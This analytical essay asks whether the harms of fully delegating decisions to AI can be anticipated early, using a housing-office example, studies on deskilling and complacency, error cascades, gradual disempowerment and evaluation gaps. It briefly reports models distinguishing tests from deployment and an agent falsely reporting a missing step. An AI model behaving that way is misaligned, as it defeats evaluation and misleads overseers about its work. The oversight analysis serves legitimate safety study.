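# Can the risks of fully delegating decisions to machines be anticipated early in AI deployment?

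## What full delegation is, and why its risks might be unknowable at first

Full delegation means letting a machine make a decision and carry it out without prior review by anyone who has a realistic chance of changing it. Banks and welfare offices have handled some decisions this way for years, mostly with fixed rules or statistical scores. AI agents (AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages) have greatly widened the range of decisions an organisation could hand over. People disagree about whether it should. Some argue for holding back because nobody can yet know what many years of unreviewed machine decisions will do to the people affected, or to the institutions that stop deciding for themselves.

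A housing office, for example, decides who receives rent benefits and whose payments to stop, and a tenant can lose their home if it makes a mistake. The office could use a program for this work in many ways, from asking it to list the relevant rules to letting it stop payments overnight without an officer checking.

### Degrees of delegation

The standard scale for such arrangements comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how human operators could share control of remote undersea vehicles with a computer, and they set out ten levels of automation. In the housing office the levels would look like this:

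| Level | What the program does with a tenant's case | What remains for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the officer has already decided | The whole decision |
| 2 | Lists the options (continue, reduce, suspend, stop) | Choosing one |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Choosing, with freedom to ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects one option | Acting on it or not |
| 5 | Selects an option and carries it out if the officer approves | Approval |
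| 6 | Selects an option and tells the officer in time to stop it | A veto |
| 7 | Stops the payment, then always reports it | Finding out afterwards |
| 8 | Stops the payment and reports it only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Stops the payment and reports it if the program judges that the officer should know | Whatever the program passes on |
| 10 | Judges whether to act at all, acts, and reports at its own discretion | Whatever the program passes on |

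At levels 5 and 6, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's decision, or can stop it, before it takes effect. From level 7 upward, the office has delegated fully.

Requiring human approval may keep a human in the loop only on paper. Suppose the program proposes stopping 400 payments a day and one officer must approve each proposal in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds per tenant. The officer sees a score and a recommendation but no reasons, and has to explain every refusal to a supervisor in writing, but no approvals. If the program gets a share e of cases wrong, and the officer catches a share c of those errors, then a share e(1 − c) of all cases still goes wrong. An officer with an afternoon for each file might catch most of the errors. At 72 seconds, c is probably close to zero, and tenants get almost the same decisions as they would at level 7,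 even though an officer signs each one. To find out whether it really has a human in the loop, the office has to measure c, which it can do by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the officer catches. Counting how often officers overrule the program isn't enough, because that number would be near zero both if the program were excellent and if officers were afraid to overrule it.

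There is also reason to expect c to fall with time, because people who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it properly (automation complacency). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages people to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny.

Volume has a similar effect on the supervision of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including individual tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the steps multiply. More reassuringly, experienced users of its coding agent interrupt it in about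 9% of turns, against 5% for newcomers, so they may be watching the agent instead of approving each step. Watching works well for code, which a programmer can roll back, but less well for a tenant whose rent money failed to arrive on the first of the month.

Full delegation differs from what some writers call full autonomy. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use an older three-level scale whose top level is a system that develops its own objectives. They use "fully autonomous" only for such a system without responsible human oversight. The housing program can be much simpler. Even a one-line rule that stops payments after an unanswered letter is full delegation if nobody checks the case before payments stop.

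### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much the office can know in advance depends on the harm. Some harms are a matter of risk, meaning the office knows the possible outcomes and their odds. It has run the program over 20,000 old cases with settled answers, the program wrongly stopped payments in 2% of them, and next year's tenants will resemble last year's. The office can then calculate the expected harm by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it does and adding up the results.

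With other harms the office faces uncertainty, which means it can list the possible outcomes but does not know their probabilities. For example, its officers may lose the ability to judge difficult cases once the program judges them (deskilling), and nobody can say how likely that is within five years. Under ignorance, the list of outcomes is incomplete. The office can add a line for "something else", but it still cannot calculate the expected harm, because even if someone guessed a probability for that line, there would be no figure for the harm to multiply it by.

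Some ignorance may also be permanent, in which case waiting for more evidence will not remove it. A contributor to *Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes planners in fields such as climate and infrastructure who now put "irreparable ignorance" at the centre of their work.

Anticipating a harm can mean naming its kind in advance ("officers will lose the skill"), estimating its probability ("one office in five within ten years"), or predicting when and where it will occur ("this office, the winter the supplier's system goes down"). Naming a harm replaces ignorance with uncertainty, and the office then knows what to watch for. A sound probability estimate turns that uncertainty into risk and lets the office weigh the harm against the benefits. Even good risk analysis doesn't predict the time and place. A fire insurer knows roughly how many houses in a city will burn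 next year, but not which ones.

Researchers have already begun to name the risks of full delegation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists immediate harms, such as scams and leaks of private information, and others that may come on gradually: deskilling, loss of critical thinking and the disempowerment of society. The paper also cites scholars who hold that harms from autonomous AI are both more important and harder to anticipate than others. Both points can be true if the difficulty is in predicting how likely the harms are and when they will occur. It would be wrong to call the long-run harms unknown without saying whether that refers to their nature, their likelihood or their timing.

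People can also identify a risk early and still worry about the wrong one. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), recall that the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

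### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known account of why a technology's bad effects are hard to avoid. People must know that the technology has or will have these effects, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge thought that these two conditions rarely hold together. A technology is easy to change when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known, control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells the main example. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of the motor car, but they could not have foreseen its effects on the air or social life. Later generations could see these effects plainly but could do little about them cheaply.

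A technology becomes harder to change through entrenchment, as other things around it come to depend on it. In the program's second month, the housing office can switch it off and hand the files back to its officers. By the sixth year, the office has closed its assessment team, landlords have arranged their rent dates around the program's schedule, and the fraud unit and the tax office rely on its output. Changing the program now means changing these arrangements too. The office has also lost its fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that could take over if it withdrew the program.

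Collingridge gave up on early prediction and focused on making decisions easy to change. He did not conclude that control is hopeless, though people often cite his dilemma as if he had. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that the rest of his work gets much less attention than the dilemma. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake costs little and they can soon put it right. Genus and Stirling therefore advise that decision-makers should prefer options with low fixed costs, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and avoid decisions that nobody can take in increments. On this advice, the housing office would hand over one type of claim in one district on a short contract, keep its assessment team, and have officers re-decide a sample of cases every week.

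Croy objects that correctability costs money and that nobody can price it at the start. No one in 1908 could have budgeted for air-pollution monitoring, because no one knew there was anything to monitor. Croy adds that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer a correctable path to any other, so one might as well choose at random. That last step seems too strong. A short contract limits the damage from many mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of, so the office has some reason to prefer it without knowing which mistake is coming. But Croy is right that under such ignorance the office cannot tell how much to pay for that protection, and that it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is pressing.

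Croy's more useful point is that ignorance comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908, because they had lived with cars. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as allowing that knowledge of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even without knowledge of the particular technology. How well people can anticipate the risks of full delegation therefore depends greatly on how new it is. A program that stops rent payments resembles older automation fairly closely, while an agent that negotiates with landlords and rewrites its own procedures resembles it much less. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives some grounds for pessimism about the newer sort. Among the risks that have proved harder to manage, it lists those that depend strongly on how people and institutions respond to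 an innovation, and those that come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. Delegation to general-purpose AI fits both descriptions.

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may entrench a measure that does not work or does harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Their report also describes an "evaluation gap" between how a system performs in pre-release tests and how it behaves in use, which makes the wait longer.

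The evidence dilemma adds to Collingridge's the problem that the rule can become entrenched as well as the technology. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think the choice between acting wrongly and acting too late is false, since legislators can revise a rule when they know more. But they concede that regulatory consensus is hard to reach and that rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. A restriction on delegation is therefore temporary only if it includes a way to end it.

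### The argument for caution

With these terms in place, the argument from ignorance goes as follows:

1. Some effects of full delegation build up over years and do not show in short trials.
2. Nobody can forecast those effects well now.
3. Some of them, once they have appeared, are beyond undoing at acceptable cost.
4. Holding back costs less than the harm it guards against, and people can relax the restriction later.
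5. So full delegation should wait.

This is related to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm.

The argument applies only to slow harms, since a short trial would catch fast ones, such as a wrongly stopped payment that produces an eviction notice within weeks. We can assess the claim about forecasting only after choosing one of the three senses of "anticipate". If forecasting means giving the time and place of a harm, the claim is true of nearly every technology and so doesn't set delegation apart. If it means naming the harm, the claim is already false for deskilling. The version worth arguing about is that we cannot estimate the harm's probability. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, since the office could rehire and retrain its officers, at a price that rises every year, but a tenant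 who lost a home in the third year will not get the intervening years back.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that holding back loses little by comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can forecast the long-run effects. Let b be the value of a year of full delegation, T the number of years the office waits, H the size of the long-run harm and p the probability that waiting prevents it. Holding back is then better if bT is less than pH. But if nobody can forecast the long-run effects, nobody knows p, and perhaps nobody knows H either. Someone who wants to keep both claims could argue that H is so large that even a tiny p would be enough, or could defend a rule for choosing without knowing the odds, though such a rule will not come from observing machines.

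The promise is to relax the restriction later, when there is new evidence, but if every housing office waits, it is not obvious where that evidence will come from. The cautious side has to rely on lab learning, which means finding harms by studying the system without using it widely.

The argument from ignorance supports delaying full delegation rather than ruling it out permanently. Adewumi and colleagues make a separate argument against fully autonomous AI. They consider putting a time limit on their opposition but reject it because, they say, some of their reasons do not expire. For instance, they argue that systems trained on human data pick up human bias and deception, which have persisted in every generation. Twenty years of good evidence about housing offices would answer the argument from ignorance but leave theirs largely unaffected.

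### The argument against waiting

Delaying delegation can also harm people. Suppose officers take nine weeks to settle a new claim and get 4% of claims wrong, while the program settles them the same day and gets 3% wrong. For every 10,000 claims that officers handle instead of the program, 100 more households get the wrong answer, and households wait a total of 90,000 weeks for a decision about their rent. Hardly anyone will blame a policy for this harm, because the office merely carried on as before. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser observe that not acting is itself a decision that shapes society. They are addressing people who want to postpone regulation, but the point applies equally to postponing use. They also ask what baseline critics are comparing AI with when they list its faults, since human advice often has similar ones.

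The rest of the case is that people discover many harms through learning by doing, which means using a technology widely and seeing what goes wrong. Studying a single car in 1908, for however long, would not have shown what cars do to city air. Similarly, a trial cannot easily reproduce landlords who work out which phrases in a tenancy agreement trigger the program, or tenants who stop applying because they expect a refusal. Tests of the most capable models have a further weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Five more years of testing might therefore teach the office less than six months of use, and delay would prolong the ignorance that is supposed to justify it.

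For harms that appear fast and that the office can repair, this seems right, and the cautious argument gives little reason to reject it. The office should try the program, count the errors and fix them. But slow harms become visible through use only as fast as they build up. If officers take eight years to lose their judgement, the office will see the loss after eight years of use, when it no longer has anyone able to take over. So the two sides disagree mainly about harms that are both slow and hard to undo, and about whether small-scale use, in one district or a few offices, would reveal such harms before everyone else had done the same.

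### How far agents already act without review

By late 2026, many organisations were already letting AI agents act without human approval. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations do so. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers covered by Pogorelec (2026) in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, over half said that their AI can act on its own. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said that agents in their organisations may make or approve material business decisions. These figures count organisations that allow some unreviewed action, however rarely. In Anthropic's data on individual actions from late 2025 and early 2026, by contrast, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared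 irreversible. But users delegated more as they gained experience. New users of the coding agent let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Willingness to delegate can also fall. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among firms already deploying autonomous agents, 56% in August allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Gaps in record-keeping and monitoring make it harder to learn from all this use. In Zorz's report, only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, and in the EY survey, only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents.

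## How delegated decisions cause harm that appears only later

An organisation that hands decisions to a machine usually sees the savings within months, while some of the harm takes years to show. The harm can build up in four ways. Supervisors stop checking the machine, staff lose the ability to do the work themselves, errors lead to further errors, and so much comes to depend on the machine that withdrawing it becomes impractical. Researchers have measured parts of each process, mostly in small or short studies. The claim that whole societies could lose control through these processes is still conjecture.

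### Supervisors stop checking

Researchers studied automation complacency long before AI agents existed, especially in aviation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A housing officer who only had to check the program's proposals would therefore be less prone to it than one who also had to answer the phone.

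If the program gets 1 case in 50 wrong, an officer who properly checks 400 proposals a day finds eight errors. If it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, the same work finds two errors a week. Checking takes as long as before but rarely finds an error, so the officer spends more time on the phone, where the effort has visible results. That can be sensible, but it does harm if checking declines faster than the program improves. Suppose the program gets 2% of cases wrong and officers catch 80% of those errors, so that 0.4% of all cases go wrong. The supplier then halves the error rate to 1%, but officers relax and catch only 30% of the errors, so 0.7% of all cases go wrong and tenants are worse off than before the program improved.

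The office may not notice that outcomes are getting worse, because its records look better. It can only count the errors that officers catch, and in this example that number falls from 1.6% of cases to 0.3%.

This complicates a common proposal for extending delegation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, and recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. The idea is reasonable, but a record of reliability means little if the reviewers behind it have stopped checking decisions. The office needs a measure that doesn't depend on their alertness, such as a second team that re-decides a random sample.

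Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make the problem worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving steps, foreseeing the consequences and following a fast stream of plans, tool calls and messages. People who face one permission request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper's authors also cite findings that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

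Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesise a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervision even worse. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports. It does not measure how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents.

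People may find it harder to adapt to agents than they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user must keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. Mistakes can also take longer to discover. Someone who trusts a bad search result often finds out the same day, but a housing officer who approves a wrong decision may hear about it months later, when the tenant appeals, or never. With so little feedback, officers seem unlikely to learn how much to trust the agent.

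Fatigue can set in during one long session, but habits seem to change over months. In Anthropic's data, users with 750 sessions behind them let the company's coding agent run without manual approval about twice as often as newcomers did. At five sessions per working day, reaching 750 takes about seven months. These figures measure willingness to skip approval and are weak evidence of how many errors people missed.

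An organisation can look for the decline before it causes harm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Like a low count of overruled decisions, all three signs could also mean that the agent has improved, so planted errors remain the clearer test. They add that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being informative once people have a reason to perform well on it.

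### People lose the skill and the office loses its fallback

Deskilling can happen because experienced people stop practising, or because newcomers never learn the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on how people use AI reflect the skills they already have and would not reveal a failure to form new ones. A firm's figures can therefore look healthy as long as its experienced staff remain.

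The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse at a task after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6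 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also asks whether doctors with some 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits.

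Other figures in the study support this caution. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with its help, below the 28.4% they had found before its introduction, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials had given reason to expect a rise of about eight percentage points. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would explain low detection both with and without AI at least as well as lost skill would. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed. Other evidence favours the deskilling explanation. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall in detection without AI after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and the second period had more male patients, who normally have more adenomas.

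If AI did cause the fall, trials could easily miss it. In the Polish data, examinations with AI did 2.9 points better than examinations without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than examinations before AI was introduced. A trial that began after AI was introduced would show the benefit but not the loss, because its comparison group would already have got worse.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise nearly disappeared once the analysis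 allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did far fewer examinations in the last phase. The researchers attribute the contrast with Poland to timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. The Polish decline may therefore have been an effect that fades after people stop using the system.

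The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, and two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations each in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, with over 4,700 matched colonoscopies and three years of follow-up. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at detection without it improved. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better afterwards, but they compared only six doctors.

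The colonoscopy evidence is a good reason to keep measuring skill, but it doesn't reliably show how fast skill fades. It may also understate the effect of full delegation, because these doctors still did every examination themselves and did many of them without AI. An officer whose program decides every case gets no practice.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a very short randomised experiment with newcomers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write two features with a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI chat assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way the gap is large, and it was widest on questions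 about finding faults in code, which is what a supervisor of AI-written code has to do. The median time was about 19.5 minutes with the assistant and 23 without, a small difference that could easily be chance.

People who left all the coding to the AI assistant gained some speed but learned less about the library. Shen and Tamkin distinguish six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. According to Anthropic, the people who learned most asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions while writing the code themselves. This suggests that the loss comes from handing over the thinking, and that people can avoid it while still using AI. But the experiment tested people right after one short task, so it cannot show whether they would have caught up over a year on the job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and today's agents can leave a learner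 far less to do.

In one accounting case, an organisation needed a skill again after its staff had partly lost it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, specialised software had handled its fixed-asset accounting, including depreciation, with hardly any manual work. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general accounting system that did not automate these tasks. Its accountants then had to work out depreciation in spreadsheets and found they had lost some of the expertise. They worried about making mistakes, with reason, since accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare.

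The loss of skill had stayed hidden while the software ran. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later case study, describes how reliance on automation makes people less aware of what they are doing, less careful to maintain their competence and less likely to assess the output. It concludes that neither workers nor managers may notice their skills eroding. The evidence from the Finnish firm is detailed but narrow, since only a few of the 16 people interviewed worked on fixed assets. The firm also recovered, so the harm in this case was not catastrophic.

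Some researchers have found no deskilling from business software, while others have found that staff lose knowledge of the task as they gain knowledge of the system. Knowing the system can keep their performance up for years, but if the organisation withdraws it, they need to know the task again.

An office can lose its human fallback through ordinary staff turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. Say the housing office has 20 officers who can judge difficult cases, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements never learn to work without the program. After t years, 20 × 0.85^t of the original officers remain, which is about nine after five years and four after ten. If the office needs eight of them to work without the program, it loses its fallback during the sixth year. Payments still go out as usual. But without anyone choosing it, full delegation has become much harder to reverse,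 because the office would have to train a new team with too few experienced people to run the service in the meantime.

The office could anticipate this, because the date follows from personnel records it already keeps. It can also detect fading skill by having officers decide some cases without the program every month and comparing the results with those from before delegation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work to preserve skill as well. Whether this is enough is still unknown. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

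### One error leads to others

Suppose the housing program records the wrong end date for a tenancy. It stops the payment, and the tenant falls behind with the rent. The fraud unit's software counts the arrears as a warning sign and gives the tenant's next application a worse score. Every step after the first follows correctly from the wrong records.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model such chains among AI agents with a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. In its simplest form, the rate of incidents at time t is

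λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate at which incidents occur for unrelated reasons, and tᵢ are the times of past incidents. The function φ gives the extra rate that a past incident contributes, and it shrinks as the incident recedes. Yan and colleagues distinguish two types of incident. In a "state incident" the agent has or reports a false picture of its project, and in an "action incident" it tries something that it cannot or may not do. Each type can make both types more likely. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step.

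The total area under φ is the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers directly. Call it n. Those n incidents trigger n² more, then n³, and so on, so one initial incident leads to this many in total:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

If each error causes n further errors on average, one initial error leads to a total of 2 errors, including the first, at n = 0.5, 10 at n = 0.9 and 20 at n = 0.95. If n reaches 1, the total has no limit. When n is close to 1, a small increase in how errors spread can therefore greatly increase the harm, even if the program makes no more initial mistakes. If supervisors' checks prevent half of the follow-on errors, n falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the total from 10 to about 1.8, but this reduction is lost when they stop checking.

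To find out whether agents' errors cluster, Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing about past incidents improves predictions of later ones. They used two datasets. *AgentLogs* contains records of coding agents working on GitHub. They kept 163 sessions from it and tested the predictions on 78 sessions, with 52 incidents, that they had not used to fit the model. *ODCV-Bench* contains 950 runs in which agents faced conflicts between their goals and their constraints, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

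| Data and prediction | Gain from knowing past incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentLogs*, timing of incidents | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| *AgentLogs*, timing and type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| *ODCV-Bench*, whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The history of incidents helped in all three tests, but only moderately. A nat is a natural-log unit for measuring how much probability a model assigned to what happened. Spread evenly over the 52 incidents, the 10 nats would amount to the model assigning each incident about 20% more probability than a model without memory.

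Better prediction does not prove that one error causes another, because errors also cluster when a task is hard throughout. The comparison models account for some differences in difficulty, for instance by including the repository or the scenario, but they cannot capture every difference. The authors call their analyses exploratory and their labels provisional, and they tried other versions of the model before settling on the larger test set. The model assumes that supervision weakens the spread of errors. The values of n above are illustrations, not estimates for any real agent.

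Yan and colleagues cite experiments that support a causal link more directly. When researchers planted errors in the earlier steps of a model's work, its accuracy on later steps fell, including in larger models. The effect did not appear in the models they tested that reason at length before answering, so n may well fall as models improve. Results for groups of agents conflict. In one study of six multi-agent systems, a single planted error could spread widely and leave the agents agreeing on something false. In another study, false statements faded as agents passed them along, though some true information was also lost.

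In a coding session, such a chain takes minutes, but it can take months if the error sits in a database until another office uses it. The housing office can estimate n fairly early by tracing each incident to its origin, because over a long period n equals the share of incidents that stem from earlier ones. If nine in ten do, n is about 0.9. However, a trial in one district will tend to underestimate n, because errors that would have spread to the fraud unit or the tax office stop at the edge of the trial.

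### Withdrawal becomes too expensive

An organisation can know that a machine does harm and still keep it. Suppose the housing program does £500,000 more harm a year than officers would, and the office plans ten years ahead. Going back to officers would then prevent £5 million of harm over that period. In the first year, going back would cost £1 million, so the office should do it. By the sixth year, the fallback has gone and other agencies rely on the program's output, so going back would cost £8 million. If the office discovers the harm only then, it will keep a program it knows is worse. The Finnish accountants' case is evidence that withdrawal can be hard in practice, although their firm went through with it.

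Competition can bring organisations to this point even if they foresee it. Suppose ten housing offices rely on a shared pool of experienced officers to help when a system fails. An office that delegates saves £1 million a year but no longer trains people for the pool, which costs each of the ten offices £200,000 a year in slower recovery. Delegating therefore leaves that office £800,000 a year better off, whatever the others do. When all ten delegate, each saves £1 million a year but loses £2 million, and none can gain by going back alone.

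Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. In their view, people lose influence as machines take over these roles, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Each organisation has a good local reason to hand over more to machines, and those that refuse fall behind. Changes in one area also weaken people's influence in others, for example when companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape the law.

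Kulveit and colleagues discuss several forerunners of this idea. In 2019, Paul Christiano suggested that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of everything else. A housing office can easily measure how fast it settles claims, but it takes years to find out whether tenants kept their homes. In 2023, Critch and Russell described "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure. They expected companies to gain speed by automating their internal work and by preferring to deal with other fully automated companies. If that is right, a company with human reviewers would lose business for being slow, however good its decisions were.

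*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI development depends on chip factories, power grids, investors and stable governments. If AI weakened economies and political systems as badly as these scenarios suppose, it could also disrupt its own development, giving people time to change course. But an interruption would not restore the fallback that organisations had lost, so people would not necessarily regain control over decisions they had already delegated.

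It is also doubtful that influence depends so heavily on being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are very careful not to offend them. Defenders of the argument could reply that pensioners vote in political systems that took shape when governments needed their populations, and that these systems could change over decades. The disagreement is largely about whether voting and property rights would last if people lost their economic leverage, and studies of today's AI agents can't settle that.

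Competition doesn't always favour delegating more decisions to machines. Customers, insurers and courts can make unreviewed mistakes expensive, and some laws require human oversight. Plumb reports a drop in firms' readiness to allow unreviewed changes to live systems. The drop covers only one month, but it suggests that many firms can still hold back when they want to. The ten housing offices could also escape their trap if a ministry paid for the shared pool of officers.

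So far, the evidence that delegated decisions are hard to take back comes from individual organisations, while gradual disempowerment across a society is a forecast without a date. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe would take years or decades, so if little has changed by 2030, a supporter can say that it is still too early to tell. Parts of their argument can be tested sooner. The housing office could switch the program off once a year and record how long staff take to restore normal service by hand. If that takes three days in the first year and three weeks in the fourth, dependence is growing, and the office can act while it still has officers who can train new ones. Similar exercises in many organisations would also show whether they are all counting on the same few people to help in an emergency.

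## Why tests before release miss long-run harms

Switching the program off once a year measures dependence only after an office has begun to delegate. It would be better to find the harm before release, when developers and buyers already run many tests. But the results often don't carry over to real use, a problem called the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as more reliable models.

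Better tests could close part of this gap. For example, many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer using shortcuts. But some of the gap would remain even if every test were well made.

### Rare failures

Suppose the housing program handles n independent test cases without one serious failure. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero, because the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is then the one for which

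(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
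| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 10,000 trials without a serious failure, an office that decides 400 cases a day would still have to allow for one about every eight working days, which it could probably cope with. A model that passed the same test and makes a million decisions a day for many organisations could seriously harm up to 300 people a day. These are the highest rates consistent with the test result, and the true rate may be far lower.

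*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. When the paper was published, Google's test fleet had driven roughly 1.3 million miles.

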